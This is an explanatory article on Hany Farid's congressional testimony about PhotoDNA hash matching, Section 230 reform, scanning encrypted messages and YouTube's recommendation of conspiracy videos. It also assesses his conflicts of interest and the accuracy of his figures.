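# Hany Farid's testimony to Congress on online platforms, Section 230 and deepfakes

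## Who Hany Farid is, what Section 230 says, and when he testified

Hany Farid is an American computer scientist who works in digital forensics, the analysis of images, audio and video to find out whether someone has altered or fabricated them. Between September 2019 and November 2024 he testified to US congressional committees at least four times. Two of these hearings dealt with harmful material on online platforms and two with deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, often to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. Much of what he asked for on platforms would require changing Section 230, a 1996 law under which online services are generally not liable for what their users post.

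### Career

Farid earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania in 1997 and joined the Dartmouth College faculty after two years of postdoctoral work at MIT. At the time, people faked photographs by hand in programs such as Photoshop. According to Dartmouth's *Hany Farid Awarded McGuire Prize for Digital Forensics Work* (2026), he built tools that detect the subtle computational traces this editing leaves and that federal law enforcement and the courts came to use to authenticate evidence. At his first 2019 hearing, he explained that manipulation leaves statistical, geometric or physical traces that a program can detect even when a viewer sees nothing wrong. The official transcript of that hearing is the House Science Committee's *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2020).

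Farid studied, for example, a photograph of Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, in his back yard with a rifle. Sceptics had long argued that the shadows in it could not all come from one light. Farid built a three-dimensional model of the scene, found that the sun alone could have cast every shadow, and concluded that the photograph was almost certainly unaltered.

In April 2018 The Dartmouth's *Computer science professor Hany Farid to leave College for Berkeley* (2018) reported that Farid would move to the University of California, Berkeley, where his wife, the vision scientist Emily Cooper, had received an offer. He moved in 2019 and held a joint appointment there in electrical engineering and computer science and in the School of Information. He testified at all four hearings while at Berkeley. He returned to Dartmouth in 2026, according to his current faculty page there,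 *Professor Hany Farid*.

### Hash matching

Farid's best-known tool is PhotoDNA, which he developed with Microsoft to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among uploaded images. It works by hash matching, which he brings up repeatedly in his testimony because he regards it as proof that platforms can police some content automatically.

First, an analyst, for instance at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, looks at an image and confirms that it is illegal. Software then computes a signature, or hash, for it. PhotoDNA does this by reducing the picture to a standard form and recording how brightness varies across it, which yields a short string of numbers. The signature goes on a list that companies can hold without holding the images.

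When a user uploads a picture, the platform computes its signature in the same way and compares it with the list. If the signature is close enough to a listed one, the platform can block the upload and report it. An ordinary cryptographic hash, which engineers use to check that a file has arrived intact, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so anyone could defeat it by resizing the image. A hash like PhotoDNA's changes only slightly when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, and the software tolerates small differences. The operator has to choose how much difference to allow, since a looser threshold catches more altered copies but also raises the risk of flagging an innocent picture that resembles a listed one.

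Hash matching cannot recognise new material because it only measures the distance between strings of numbers, without judging what a picture depicts. A new photograph of abuse or a new deepfake passes through until somebody finds it, reviews it and adds its signature to the list. The platform must also be able to read the file. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the company's servers cannot check it, and any matching would have to take place on the user's device.

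US law requires a platform that learns of apparent CSAM to report it to NCMEC, but does not require the platform to search for it. NCMEC still received 132,000 reports in 2010 and 36 million in 2023, most of them from electronic service providers, according to Farid's (2024) written statement in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*. For other kinds of harmful material, a platform's incentive to search depends a good deal on its legal liability, which Section 230 limits.

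### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 after a 1995 New York court ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. An anonymous user had posted on one of Prodigy's message boards, accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The court held that Prodigy was responsible for the post, as a newspaper is for its articles, because the company screened its boards. A company that screened nothing would have faced less legal risk. Section 230 removed this penalty for content moderation, the work of finding, removing, limiting or labelling users' material. Its two separate protections are in paragraphs (c)(1) and (c)(2).

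Suppose a customer falsely writes on a review site that a local plumber robbed her house. The plumber can sue the customer for defamation, but if he also sues the site, Section 230(c)(1) will normally defeat that claim. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The court therefore asks whether the defendant runs or uses such a service (nearly any website qualifies), whether the claim would hold it responsible as a publisher, and whether somebody else supplied the content. Here all three are true, so the case against the site usually ends before the expensive stages of litigation.

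The site generally keeps its protection even if the plumber has told it that the review is a lie. A bookshop that knowingly goes on selling a defamatory book can be liable for it, but since *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 appeals court decision, courts have generally refused to apply that rule to online services. Nothing in (c)(1) requires a site to moderate, so a site with no review team has the same defence as one with a large and careful team.

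The protection covers only other people's content. If the site's own staff had written the accusation, the plumber could sue the site like any other author. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and arguments about whether the law covers AI-generated material depend largely on those words.

Paragraph (c)(2) covers the opposite complaint, where the site deletes the review and the customer sues to get it back. The site has a defence if it acted in good faith to restrict material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the First Amendment would stop the government from suppressing the same words. A further clause covers companies that supply filtering tools to others. Courts have often used (c)(1) instead to dismiss suits over removed posts, because deciding what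 to take down is also a publisher's decision, so the good-faith condition has mattered less than its wording suggests.

People who want to change the law often want to change only one of these halves. At the November 2024 hearing, Dorota Mani, whose daughter's classmates had used AI to make sexually explicit images of the girl, called for reform of Section 230 but asked senators to leave (c)(2) alone.

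The law also has exemptions. The most relevant to Farid's subject is that Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal prosecution. If the post were a CSAM image and the company knowingly distributed it, the Justice Department could bring charges. Courts have limited this exemption to prosecutions, so (c)(1) can still block a victim's civil suit under the same criminal statutes. The exemption also doesn't cover state prosecutors, who may enforce state law only to the extent that it is consistent with Section 230. Separate exemptions cover intellectual property, communications privacy and, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking.

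Section 230 is a defence, so it matters only when a plaintiff has a claim that could otherwise succeed. Many false statements about health or politics break no law, and a plaintiff who sued a platform over them would lose even without Section 230.

### The hearings

A congressional witness can put evidence on the record in three ways. The first is a written statement, which the committee prints in full. Farid's statement for November 2024 runs past ten pages, with illustrations and numbered recommendations. The second is a short oral statement at the hearing. When Farid testified in September 2019, the chair, Representative Mikie Sherrill, allowed each witness five minutes to speak and each member five minutes for questions. The third is answering questions for the record, which members send in writing after the hearing. The committee prints the answers with the transcript. Senators at the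 2024 hearing had two weeks to submit their questions, and the witnesses then had another two weeks to reply.

Farid told senators in 2024 that he needed about 20 seconds of audio to clone a voice, but he gave the figure as 30 seconds in his written statement. The difference matters little here, but where his spoken and written figures differ, the written ones are better to rely on because spoken figures tend to be less precise.

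Official transcripts cover the September 2019 and November 2024 hearings. The 2024 transcript is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025). *Holding Tech Companies Accountable* (Farid, 2020), a magazine extract, gives the date, title and subcommittees for the October 2019 hearing, and the Benton Institute's *A Country in Crisis* (2020) gives the same details for June 2020. The table lists only confirmed appearances, and Farid may well have testified on other occasions.

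| Date | Committee | Hearing title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2019 | House Science, Space, and Technology (Investigations and Oversight) | Online Imposters and Disinformation | Deepfakes and disinformation campaigns |
| 16 October 2019 | House Energy and Commerce (Communications and Technology; Consumer Protection and Commerce) | Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers | Section 230 and content moderation |
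| 24 June 2020 | House Energy and Commerce (the same two subcommittees) | A Country in Crisis: How Disinformation Online Is Dividing the Nation | Disinformation on online platforms |
| 19 November 2024 | Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security) | Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams | Deepfakes, fraud and intimate imagery |

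### Affiliations

Farid appeared at these hearings as a Berkeley professor, but he also had ties to organisations with a stake in the outcome. In 2019 he was a senior adviser to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that presses technology companies to remove extremist material. The group wanted platforms to adopt eGLYPH, a hash-matching tool for extremist content. Its notice of the October hearing, *CEP Senior Adviser Dr. Hany Farid Testifies Before House Energy & Commerce Committee*, credits Farid with developing the tool.

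He was also a paid adviser to Truepic, which sells technology for authenticating photographs at the moment of capture, and he disclosed this at the September 2019 hearing. Truepic had bought his earlier start-up, Fourandsix Technologies, the year before. Just after naming Facebook and Google, he told the House Science Committee that he and a fellow witness, Siwei Lyu, received research funding from large technology companies. He sharply criticized both companies at the same hearing, so the funding does not seem to have softened his criticism much.

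By November 2024 Farid had a more direct commercial interest. In 2022 he had co-founded GetReal Labs, which detects deepfakes for organisations and individuals. OODA Loop's *GetReal Labs Emerges From Stealth to Tackle Deepfakes* reported that the venture capital firm Ballistic Ventures had incubated the company with him for two years before its public launch. The biography at the head of his written statement lists degrees, university posts and fellowships, but no companies. Farid never mentions a company of his own in the lightly edited transcript of the session (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). The chair, Senator John Hickenlooper, introduced him only by his roles at Berkeley.

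Farid disclosed this to the committee later, in his answers to questions for the record, after the senators had finished questioning him in person. Senator Maria Cantwell asked what technologies people were developing to detect deepfake audio. Farid answered that most of the effort was in universities but that a few companies were working on it, "including a company that I co-founded (GetReal Labs)". The company, by then called GetReal Security, closed a $17.5 million funding round in March 2025, and its announcement, GetReal Security (2025), names him as chief science officer and a new board member.

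Two other connections are less clear-cut. Truepic's head of public affairs, Mounir Ibrahim, sat on the same 2024 panel, and Farid cited the company's approach as an example of the only kind of tool that works at the scale of the internet. It is uncertain whether Farid was still advising Truepic then. He had advised the Content Authenticity Initiative since June 2023. This Adobe-led group promotes content credentials, signed information attached to a file that records where it came from and how it was edited. In written answers to Senator Brian Schatz, Farid named the initiative as a leader in the field but did not mention that he advised it.

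These interests are a reason to read his 2024 recommendations with some care. In particular, he said that AI companies, social networks and banks should carry the burden of deploying protective technology, and a firm like GetReal could expect to sell to some of them. The interests are a weaker reason to doubt his account of how well detection works, because that account is unlikely to help sell detection tools. He told senators to expect 90 to 95 percent accuracy "on a good day", and he wrote to Schatz that he saw no obvious path to tools accurate enough for the average consumer.

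## October 2019: making legal protection depend on reasonable moderation

On 16 October 2019 Farid and five other witnesses testified to two House subcommittees about Section 230. The official transcript is the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2021). When the chair, Representative Mike Doyle, asked who thought platforms could moderate better, all six raised their hands, including the witnesses from Reddit and Google. None of them wanted to repeal the law, but they disagreed about whether a company's legal protection should depend on reasonable moderation. Farid thought it should, and drew mainly on the history of PhotoDNA.

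### Five years without a tool

In his written statement, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid recalled that by the mid-1990s NCMEC thought CSAM was on its way to becoming a "solved problem", but the internet reversed that progress. In 2003 Attorney General John Ashcroft called in technology executives and asked them to propose a solution. Farid wrote that they did nothing for five years. In 2008 Microsoft invited him to the companies' yearly meeting on the subject. He began working with Microsoft's researchers, and within a year they had built and deployed PhotoDNA.

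Farid concluded that the companies had lacked the will to act, since the technology was within reach. He suspected they feared that showing they could remove CSAM efficiently would leave them no excuse for ignoring other abuses. He presented this motive as his opinion and offered no documents as evidence. The speed of the work does support the narrower claim that companies could have had a tool for known images years earlier.

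In 2018 NCMEC received nearly 18 million reports covering more than 45 million files, and Farid attributed over 95 percent of them to PhotoDNA. Companies can therefore find a lot of known material when they look for it. The percentage is poor evidence of how much new material there is, because PhotoDNA can only find images that are already listed.

Farid's legal history is less reliable. He wrote that *New York v. Ferber* made it illegal to create, distribute or possess CSAM. In that 1982 case, the Supreme Court upheld a New York law against distributing sexual material involving children, and held that the First Amendment does not protect such material even if it is not legally obscene. The ruling did not create a crime or concern private possession, and the Court upheld a ban on possession only in 1990, in *Osborne v. Ohio*. The mistake barely weakens his argument, because both rulings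 were long settled when Ashcroft met the executives.

At the hearing, Farid called it "pathetic" that no tool had gone beyond PhotoDNA in a decade. Katherine Oyama, a policy executive at Google, said this was untrue of Google. The company had built CSAI Match, which fingerprints abuse videos, and a newer tool that she said had made identifying such material seven times faster.

### Matching known files and judging new ones

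Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had told Congress in 2018 that AI would take over much of the work of moderation within five to ten years. Farid answered with some arithmetic. Facebook had recently demonstrated software that told a photograph of broccoli from one of marijuana, and he gave its accuracy as 91 percent. Facebook received about a billion uploads a day, so at that rate it would make

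1,000,000,000 × 0.09 = 90,000,000 mistakes a day.

Farid put PhotoDNA's error rate at about 1 in 50 billion. At that rate, the same billion daily uploads would produce about one mistake every 50 days. The error rate he gave for AI is 4.5 billion times higher, which is why he said AI would have to improve by "nine orders of magnitude".

The 91 percent is probably not an accuracy rate. Farid's source for the demonstration, The New York Times' *Facebook's A.I. Whiz Now Faces the Task of Cleaning It Up* (2019), does not contain the figure. Hamilton's *Facebook used pictures of weed and broccoli to showcase the breakneck speed* reported that the software had identified the marijuana with 93.77 percent certainty and the broccoli with 88.39 percent, an average of 91.08 percent. If Farid's figure came from these numbers, it measures how confident the software was about two pictures, both of which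 it apparently got right, and can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Farid told the committee that the PhotoDNA figure was a false alarm rate, so it covers innocent pictures that the software flags but not illegal ones that it misses. He did not specify whether it applies to each upload or to each comparison of an upload with one listed signature. With a hypothetical list of a million signatures, a billion uploads a day would require a million billion comparisons. An error rate of 1 in 50 billion comparisons would produce 20,000 false alarms a day.

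PhotoDNA only detects images already on a list, while a classifier like Facebook's has to classify pictures that nobody has reviewed. Farid told Representative Robert Latta that platforms could reliably block material after someone had identified it, but that catching something like the Christchurch video on its first upload was "incredibly difficult". The video was a gunman's livestream of his March 2019 attack on two New Zealand mosques. Facebook took roughly an hour to remove it, and the company's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, told The New York Times that its software had missed the video because it looked unlike anything uploaded before.

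Some moderation systems rely on people to make the first decision and on software to find similar posts. Fortune (2020) described Facebook's "similarity matching" with the example of a false post claiming that surgical masks contained carcinogens. After human fact-checkers had reviewed the post and Facebook had taken it down, the software could look for a reworded version with a slightly different picture.

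Farid's practical conclusion holds up better than his numbers. He wanted AI to sort material for human reviewers, and he expected companies to need those reviewers for years. Even a system that is right 99 percent of the time makes ten million mistakes in a billion uploads, and people who want to evade it will adapt. Schroepfer did not expect full automation soon either. In IEEE Spectrum's 2020 interview *Q&A*, he reported that of the hate speech Facebook removed in the first quarter of that year, AI had found 88.8 percent before any user reported it, though this figure excludes hate speech that nobody found.

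AI has improved enormously since then, and by 2025 general-purpose models could analyze a picture together with its caption and apply a written policy to both, without separate training for each rule. But large-scale moderation still produced many errors. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals the previous month may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of items a day, so this would mean hundreds of thousands of daily errors. Some of these came from human reviewers or the rules themselves, so the estimate doesn't measure the software alone. Meta responded by limiting proactive automated scanning mostly to serious violations such as terrorism and child exploitation. The models of 2026 are better still, but at a billion uploads a day, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean a million mistakes a day.

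Farid also thought that the companies employed far too few moderators and safety staff. In his written answer to Representative Kathy Castor in *Additional Questions for the Record*, he compared Facebook's staffing with that of city police forces. Facebook had about 2.3 billion monthly users and, by its own count, 30,000 moderators. Farid added 10,000 safety staff to be generous, which made one worker for roughly every 60,000 users. Large American cities have about one police employee for every 200 residents, or roughly 300 times as many per person.

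The ratio is roughly right, but policing is a weak benchmark because software screens posts before moderators see them and most users need no policing. IEEE Spectrum counted 15,000 content reviewers and 20,000 other safety and security employees in 2020. Farid therefore probably overstated the number of reviewers, though the combined total of 35,000 is close to his figure.

### What Farid asked for

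When Representative Jan Schakowsky asked Farid during questioning what he would change, he said that Section 230's protection should be "a privilege, not a right", and that a company should have to show it was moderating reasonably. His written statement had not mentioned Section 230. He wanted carve-outs for small platforms, because the large companies had grown without such rules and new ones would have to compete under them. He also said the rules had to be clear, consistent and transparent.

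He took the legal idea from another witness, Danielle Citron, then a law professor at Boston University. Citron (2019), in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, set out an amendment she had drafted with Benjamin Wittes. It would keep the protection in (c)(1) only for a provider that "takes reasonable steps to address known unlawful uses of its services" that seriously harm others. A court would look at the company's practices as a whole, so the company would not lose the protection over one bad decision. The court would also allow for differences between services. For example, a network with millions of daily posts cannot answer every complaint within a day, but it may be able to block copies of files it has already found unlawful.

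Citron's wording would cover only part of what Farid complained about. His opening remarks listed conspiracy theories and disinformation alongside CSAM and drug sales, but much of the conspiracy and disinformation content is legal. Farid wanted platforms to enforce their own terms of service against such material, and the wording would not require this.

### How a lawsuit would run

Citron gave the committee the example of a man whose former partner had impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent thousands of men to his home. The man complained to Grindr 50 times and got no help. After he sued, Grindr said its technology could not track IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The impersonator did the same on SCRUFF, a smaller dating app, which promptly banned the IP address.

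The man, Matthew Herrick, lost his case. A federal court in New York found that Section 230 barred most of his claims, and an appeals court agreed in March 2019. Under Citron's amendment, Grindr could still ask the court to dismiss the claim under Section 230, but the judge would have to decide whether Grindr took reasonable steps against unlawful uses that it knew about.

Herrick could cite his 50 complaints as evidence that Grindr knew about the harassment. The harassment was serious, and SCRUFF's response suggests that a ban was feasible. Grindr could reply with evidence about its wider practices, for instance that it handled most complaints quickly and had failed only in an unusual case. If the court accepted this, Grindr would keep its protection even though it had failed Herrick. If not, Herrick could proceed, but he would still have to prove his underlying claims, such as negligence.

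On a motion to dismiss, a judge normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Whether a company behaved reasonably depends heavily on facts, so a plaintiff with a detailed complaint could often get past this stage and into the exchange of evidence, where the large costs begin. Citron, however, expected courts to settle the question on the motion to dismiss. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, told the committee that for a litigator the reasonableness standard was "terrifying", especially for a small business. The difficulty of ending such cases early is probably the best objection to the proposal, and Farid did not answer it. When Representative Darren Soto asked him about court remedies, he said that he was a technologist and should not be the one to answer.

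The Grindr case also raises a problem for Farid's exemption for small platforms. Citron used it to argue against distinguishing platforms by size, since the smaller service had behaved better. She worried most about sites that make abuse their business, such as those devoted to deepfake pornography. Many of these are small, so an exemption based only on size would protect them. Her statement included narrower alternatives that would deny immunity to any service that solicits illegal content or deliberately leaves it up, and one of these could remove that protection.

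### Over-removal, competition and advertising

McSherry worried mainly that companies facing more liability would delete lawful speech, because deleting a post costs less than defending it in court. She said they were already bad at judging what to remove. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content in December 2018, it published examples of images it would still allow, and its own filter then flagged them. Platforms had also flagged videos in an archive documenting war atrocities. If every complaint created a duty to investigate, people could silence someone by flooding a platform with complaints.

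Farid replied that moderators will always make mistakes in both directions, but that platforms were making "way more" of them by leaving material up. He compared the 45 million files reported to NCMEC with wrongful removals, but nobody at the hearing had a count of those, so this was a judgement about which harm matters more. In his written answers, Farid called the slippery-slope argument "lazy". He said the EFF and others had predicted in 2008 that PhotoDNA would lead platforms to over-remove other content, and that this had not happened.

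PhotoDNA is a poor test of McSherry's prediction because she was worried about posts whose legality is hard to judge. The 2018 sex-trafficking exemption is a closer comparison. It exposed websites to liability for knowingly facilitating trafficking, and Craigslist closed its personal ads. Representative Tom O'Halleran asked Farid about this example in a written question, but Farid answered with PhotoDNA instead. Citron conceded at the hearing that some platforms had reacted to the 2018 law by removing far too much sexual expression, while others did nothing. She blamed the law's focus on what a company knew, since a company can avoid knowing by not looking. Her own draft also refers to "known" unlawful uses, so it may not entirely remove the incentive not to look.

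Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, described the same dilemma. If Reddit were liable for its users' posts, he said, it would have to either stop looking at them or remove anything remotely problematic. He feared that even a narrow exception for opioids could force Reddit to close communities where people support each other through addiction. His two extremes describe repeal better than Citron's amendment, under which a company that never moderated would risk losing its protection. His concern about legal costs applies to both, since anyone rich enough to fund a lawsuit could make Reddit defend its practices, and the company had about 500 employees, a fifth of them working on moderation. McSherry likewise warned that Facebook and Google could afford the lawyers but their smaller rivals could not. Farid agreed that this was a danger and offered the carve-outs as his answer, noting that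 British and European proposals distinguished between platforms with 8 million users and those with 3 billion.

Oyama argued that the law was already working. YouTube had removed over 9 million videos between April and June 2019. Software was the first to flag 87 percent of them, and YouTube removed 81 percent of those before anyone had watched them. She said that Section 230 made this possible, because people sue YouTube when it removes their videos. Citron's amendment would keep the good-faith protection for removals in (c)(2), which answers much of this point. The removal figures also don't measure how much harmful material stayed up. Farid said that anyone could type "buy fentanyl online" into Google and find illegal pharmacies on the first page of results. Oyama later explained that Google delists pharmacy sites when the Food and Drug Administration warns it about them.

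Farid gave Google and Reddit little credit for their efforts, which he said had come only after pressure from advertisers, Congress, the European Union and the press. He wanted to change Section 230 to add financial pressure. In his written answers, he noted that profits at Google and Facebook had risen during years of bad publicity.

TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes most technology regulation, had argued in a letter to the committee that advertising already supplies such pressure, because advertisers do not want their brands near objectionable posts. Farid said the evidence contradicted this. YouTube, he wrote, took only limited steps to protect children from predators, and only after more than three advertiser boycotts led by Disney. In his view, companies that depend on advertising want users to stay as long as possible, and outrageous material keeps them there.

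Farid's own examples give TechFreedom some support. He said repeatedly that platforms remove legal pornography effectively because it would scare advertisers away. Citron noted that Facebook changed its position on pages promoting rape after fifteen companies threatened to withdraw their advertising. Advertisers can evidently force a change when they notice a problem and care about it, but their pressure misses a good deal of harmful material, particularly in private groups and messages.

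### Scanning encrypted messages

In early 2019 Zuckerberg had announced that Facebook would introduce end-to-end encryption across its messaging services. Farid said that most reports to NCMEC came from those services, and he proposed two ways to keep hash matching once messages were encrypted.

One approach uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The sender's phone would encrypt a picture, and the server would compute the picture's signature from the encrypted data. Farid and Priyanka Singh had published a method for doing this that year. He said the company could then recognise known illegal images without learning anything about other images. However, the result of a homomorphic calculation is also encrypted, so somebody needs a key to read it. If only the users hold the key, the company cannot report a match. If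 the company can read the result, the system has to ensure that the company learns only about matches. Messaging apps would also have to add homomorphic encryption, which is much slower than the encryption they already use.

In the simpler proposal, the sender's device would compute the signature before encryption and send it alongside the message. The company could compare the signature with the list without seeing the picture. Farid wrote that this was safe because "no identifying information can be extracted from this signature".

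That claim turned out to be wrong. In December 2021 the computer scientist Anish Athalye published a neural network he had trained to reconstruct pictures from their PhotoDNA signatures. The reconstructions were blurred and about as detailed as a thumbnail, but a viewer could often make out the general content. Under Farid's design the company would receive a signature for every image anyone sent, so it could recover rough versions of many private photographs.

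In August 2021 Apple announced a more careful design. iPhones would check photographs against a list of known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud, and cryptography would stop Apple from reading any result until an account had about 30 matches. Within weeks researchers had extracted Apple's hashing program from its software and made unrelated images with identical signatures. Critics also warned that governments could demand additions to the list. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning for one type of content could lead to demands for others, the slippery-slope argument that Farid had told Congress was "difficult to take seriously".

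Farid had also answered privacy objections by comparing a phone to a living room, which the police may search with a warrant. The comparison fits a request to read one suspect's messages, but both of his proposals would check everyone's pictures without a warrant or suspicion. A reader may still think this checking worthwhile, since it would detect only known images and the harm is severe, but the living-room comparison doesn't justify it. Meta began encrypting personal messages on Messenger by default in December 2023 without adopting either method.

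### Section 230 since the hearing

Congress has not made Section 230 depend on reasonable moderation. The EARN IT Act, which Senator Lindsey Graham introduced in March 2020, came closest. The original bill let companies keep their protection against CSAM claims by following best practices that a national commission would help write, or by taking reasonable measures of their own. That July, the Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill to make the practices voluntary and remove the protection for many CSAM claims outright. Opponents feared that companies would abandon end-to-end encryption to avoid lawsuits. Senators reintroduced the bill in 2022 and 2023, but it never became law.

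Courts have continued to apply the law broadly to cases like Herrick's. In February 2025 a federal appeals court in California held that Section 230 barred design and negligence claims against Grindr by a user who had joined at 15 and whom the app had matched with adult men.

Congress has found it easier to impose specific duties. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery within 48 hours of a valid request, without amending Section 230. Some senators now want to go much further than any witness did in 2019. In December 2025 Graham and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment, hoping the deadline would force technology companies to negotiate a replacement.

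## June 2020: holding platforms responsible for what they recommend

On 24 June 2020 Farid testified by video to the same two House subcommittees, this time about disinformation. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's staff memo, *Joint Hearing on "A Country in Crisis"* (2020), named false claims about COVID-19 and racial injustice as the subjects. In late May Twitter had attached a fact-check to tweets by President Trump, who responded with an executive order asking regulators to rethink the scope of Section 230. Mark Zuckerberg had said he did not want Facebook to be the "arbiter of truth". Farid told the subcommittees that this missed the point, because platforms decide every day which posts to promote.

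### Promotion and removal

Farid's written statement, *Disinformation Online and a Country in Crisis*, is mostly about algorithmic amplification, the spread material gains when a platform's ranking or recommendation system promotes it. His example was Snap, whose chief executive had just announced that the company would stop promoting accounts linked to people who incite racial violence. Snap would not necessarily remove the accounts, so people looking for them could still find them.

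Farid explained to Representative Schakowsky how a platform comes to promote divisive posts without anyone intending it. The company shows different selections of posts to different users and measures who stays longer. Its software then favours whatever kept people on the site. If outrage and conspiracy theories hold attention, the software promotes them, and the company sells more advertising. A subscription service such as Netflix has less reason to do this because it collects the same fee however long a customer watches.

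YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, had denied that extreme content gets more engagement. Farid offered two of his own studies as evidence.

### The COVID-19 survey

*Quantifying the Reach and Belief in COVID-19 Misinformation* (Nightingale, Faddoul and Farid, 2020) reports an April 2020 survey of 500 people in the United States about 20 false and 20 true statements. Participants reported whether they had encountered each statement, whether they believed it, and whether they knew someone who believed it or probably would.

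| | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Had reached the participant | 55.7% (median 11 of 20) | 29.8% (median 6 of 20) |
| Participant believed | 57.8% (median 12) | 10.9% (median 2) |
| Participant knew a likely believer | 71.4% (median 15) | 42.7% (median 8) |

Farid's statement describes the belief percentages as shares of the statements that had reached participants. That is almost certainly a slip, because the median number of true statements participants believed is higher than the median number that had reached them. The figures fit if they are shares of all 20 statements, so participants believed about one false statement in nine.

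People who relied mainly on social media for news believed 1.41 times as many false statements as other people did. Politics made a larger difference, with people on the right believing 2.15 times as many as people on the left. Farid concluded that social media had "fueled" the misinformation, but a survey taken at one time cannot show this, because people may turn to social media when they already distrust official sources.

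True statements also travelled further than false ones, which Farid acknowledged was encouraging. *Quantifying the "infodemic"* (Altay, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2022) found a similar pattern in data on 905 billion visits to news outlets in several countries, with people turning to trustworthy outlets during the 2020 pandemic. The data cover news sites, so they reveal little about rumours that spread through private posts.

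One of the survey's false statements was that COVID-19 "was man-made in a lab". Facebook banned that claim in February 2021 and lifted the ban three months later, as the debate over the virus's origin reopened. Most US intelligence agencies still think nobody engineered the virus, but the reversal shows how hard it can be for a platform to act on such judgements during a crisis.

### What YouTube recommended

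The second study, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid's *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), measured promotion directly. Every day, the researchers' software took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos YouTube suggested next. They kept the day's 1,000 most recommended videos, and a classifier estimated how likely each was to be conspiratorial from its title, description, transcript and comments. In a test on 340 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, 78 percent of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86 percent of all the conspiratorial videos.

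Conspiratorial videos peaked at almost 10 percent of recommendations in late 2018. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer such videos, and by early June their share had fallen to about 3 percent. The published study covers 15 months and more than 8 million recommendations. Farid extended it to 20 months for Congress and reported that the share had since stayed between 3 and 5 percent, rising steadily from March 2020.

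The fall in early 2019 is good evidence for his main claim, because YouTube reduced the share by more than half without deleting the videos. Ten channels went from supplying over 20 percent of the conspiratorial recommendations to supplying less than 0.5 percent. When Representative Doris Matsui asked whether YouTube could go further, Farid said it had always had the ability.

The study is weaker evidence of what people saw. Its software visited YouTube without cookies or a viewing history, so it recorded only the default suggestions. Someone who often watched conspiracy videos would probably have received more of them, and many other people fewer. The researchers also didn't know who clicked. When Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to suggestions beside popular videos, the share of conspiracy videos peaked at only about 6 percent but rebounded after May 2019. This weighted measure,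 which Farid left out of his testimony, makes the original problem look smaller and YouTube's progress less secure.

"Conspiratorial" videos also included claims about aliens building the pyramids and prophecies of the end of the world. QAnon and similar political theories accounted for 12.6 percent of the conspiratorial recommendations. Up to February 2020 the researchers found no recommended conspiracy videos about the coronavirus, although YouTube hosted many. Farid linked the later rise to the timing of the pandemic but did not report what the new videos were about.

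He also told the committee that YouTube's algorithm was responsible for the spread of conspiracies because it recommends 70 percent of the videos people watch. This doesn't follow, because the 70 percent covers everything on the site, including music and cooking, and a viewer may reach a conspiracy video through a search, a subscription or a link from another site.

### The opposing study and later evidence

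Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Extremism*, six months before the hearing. They sorted 816 political channels into categories and estimated how recommendations moved viewers between them. Traffic flowed towards mainstream outlets such as Fox News and away from conspiracy and white-identity channels, which received almost no recommended traffic. Of four common claims about radicalization, they found partial support for only one, that recommendations keep viewers within similar material.

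Farid replied that averages hide very different experiences, and that people with a history of watching conspiracy videos could still end up in a bubble. Quartz reported a similar criticism from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thought the study's design rested on a flawed premise. Ledwich and Zaitsev had used an anonymous account, which they named as their main limitation. The criticism is fair, but it applies to Farid's study too. The two sets of results are also easier to reconcile than his reply suggests, because conspiracy videos can make up 3 to 5 percent of suggestions beside news videos while most traffic still goes to large broadcasters.

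*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) tracked what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in 2020. About 6 percent watched extremist channels, and most of these viewers already held resentful views and sought the material out. YouTube did recommend more such channels to people who watched them, as an ADL report noted. The 2020 data were collected after YouTube's 2019 changes, so they can't establish what the older system did. In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a YouTube-like site with either balanced or slanted recommendations. Short exposure barely changed their political opinions. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) treats extremism as a product of both what viewers want and what platforms reward creators for making.

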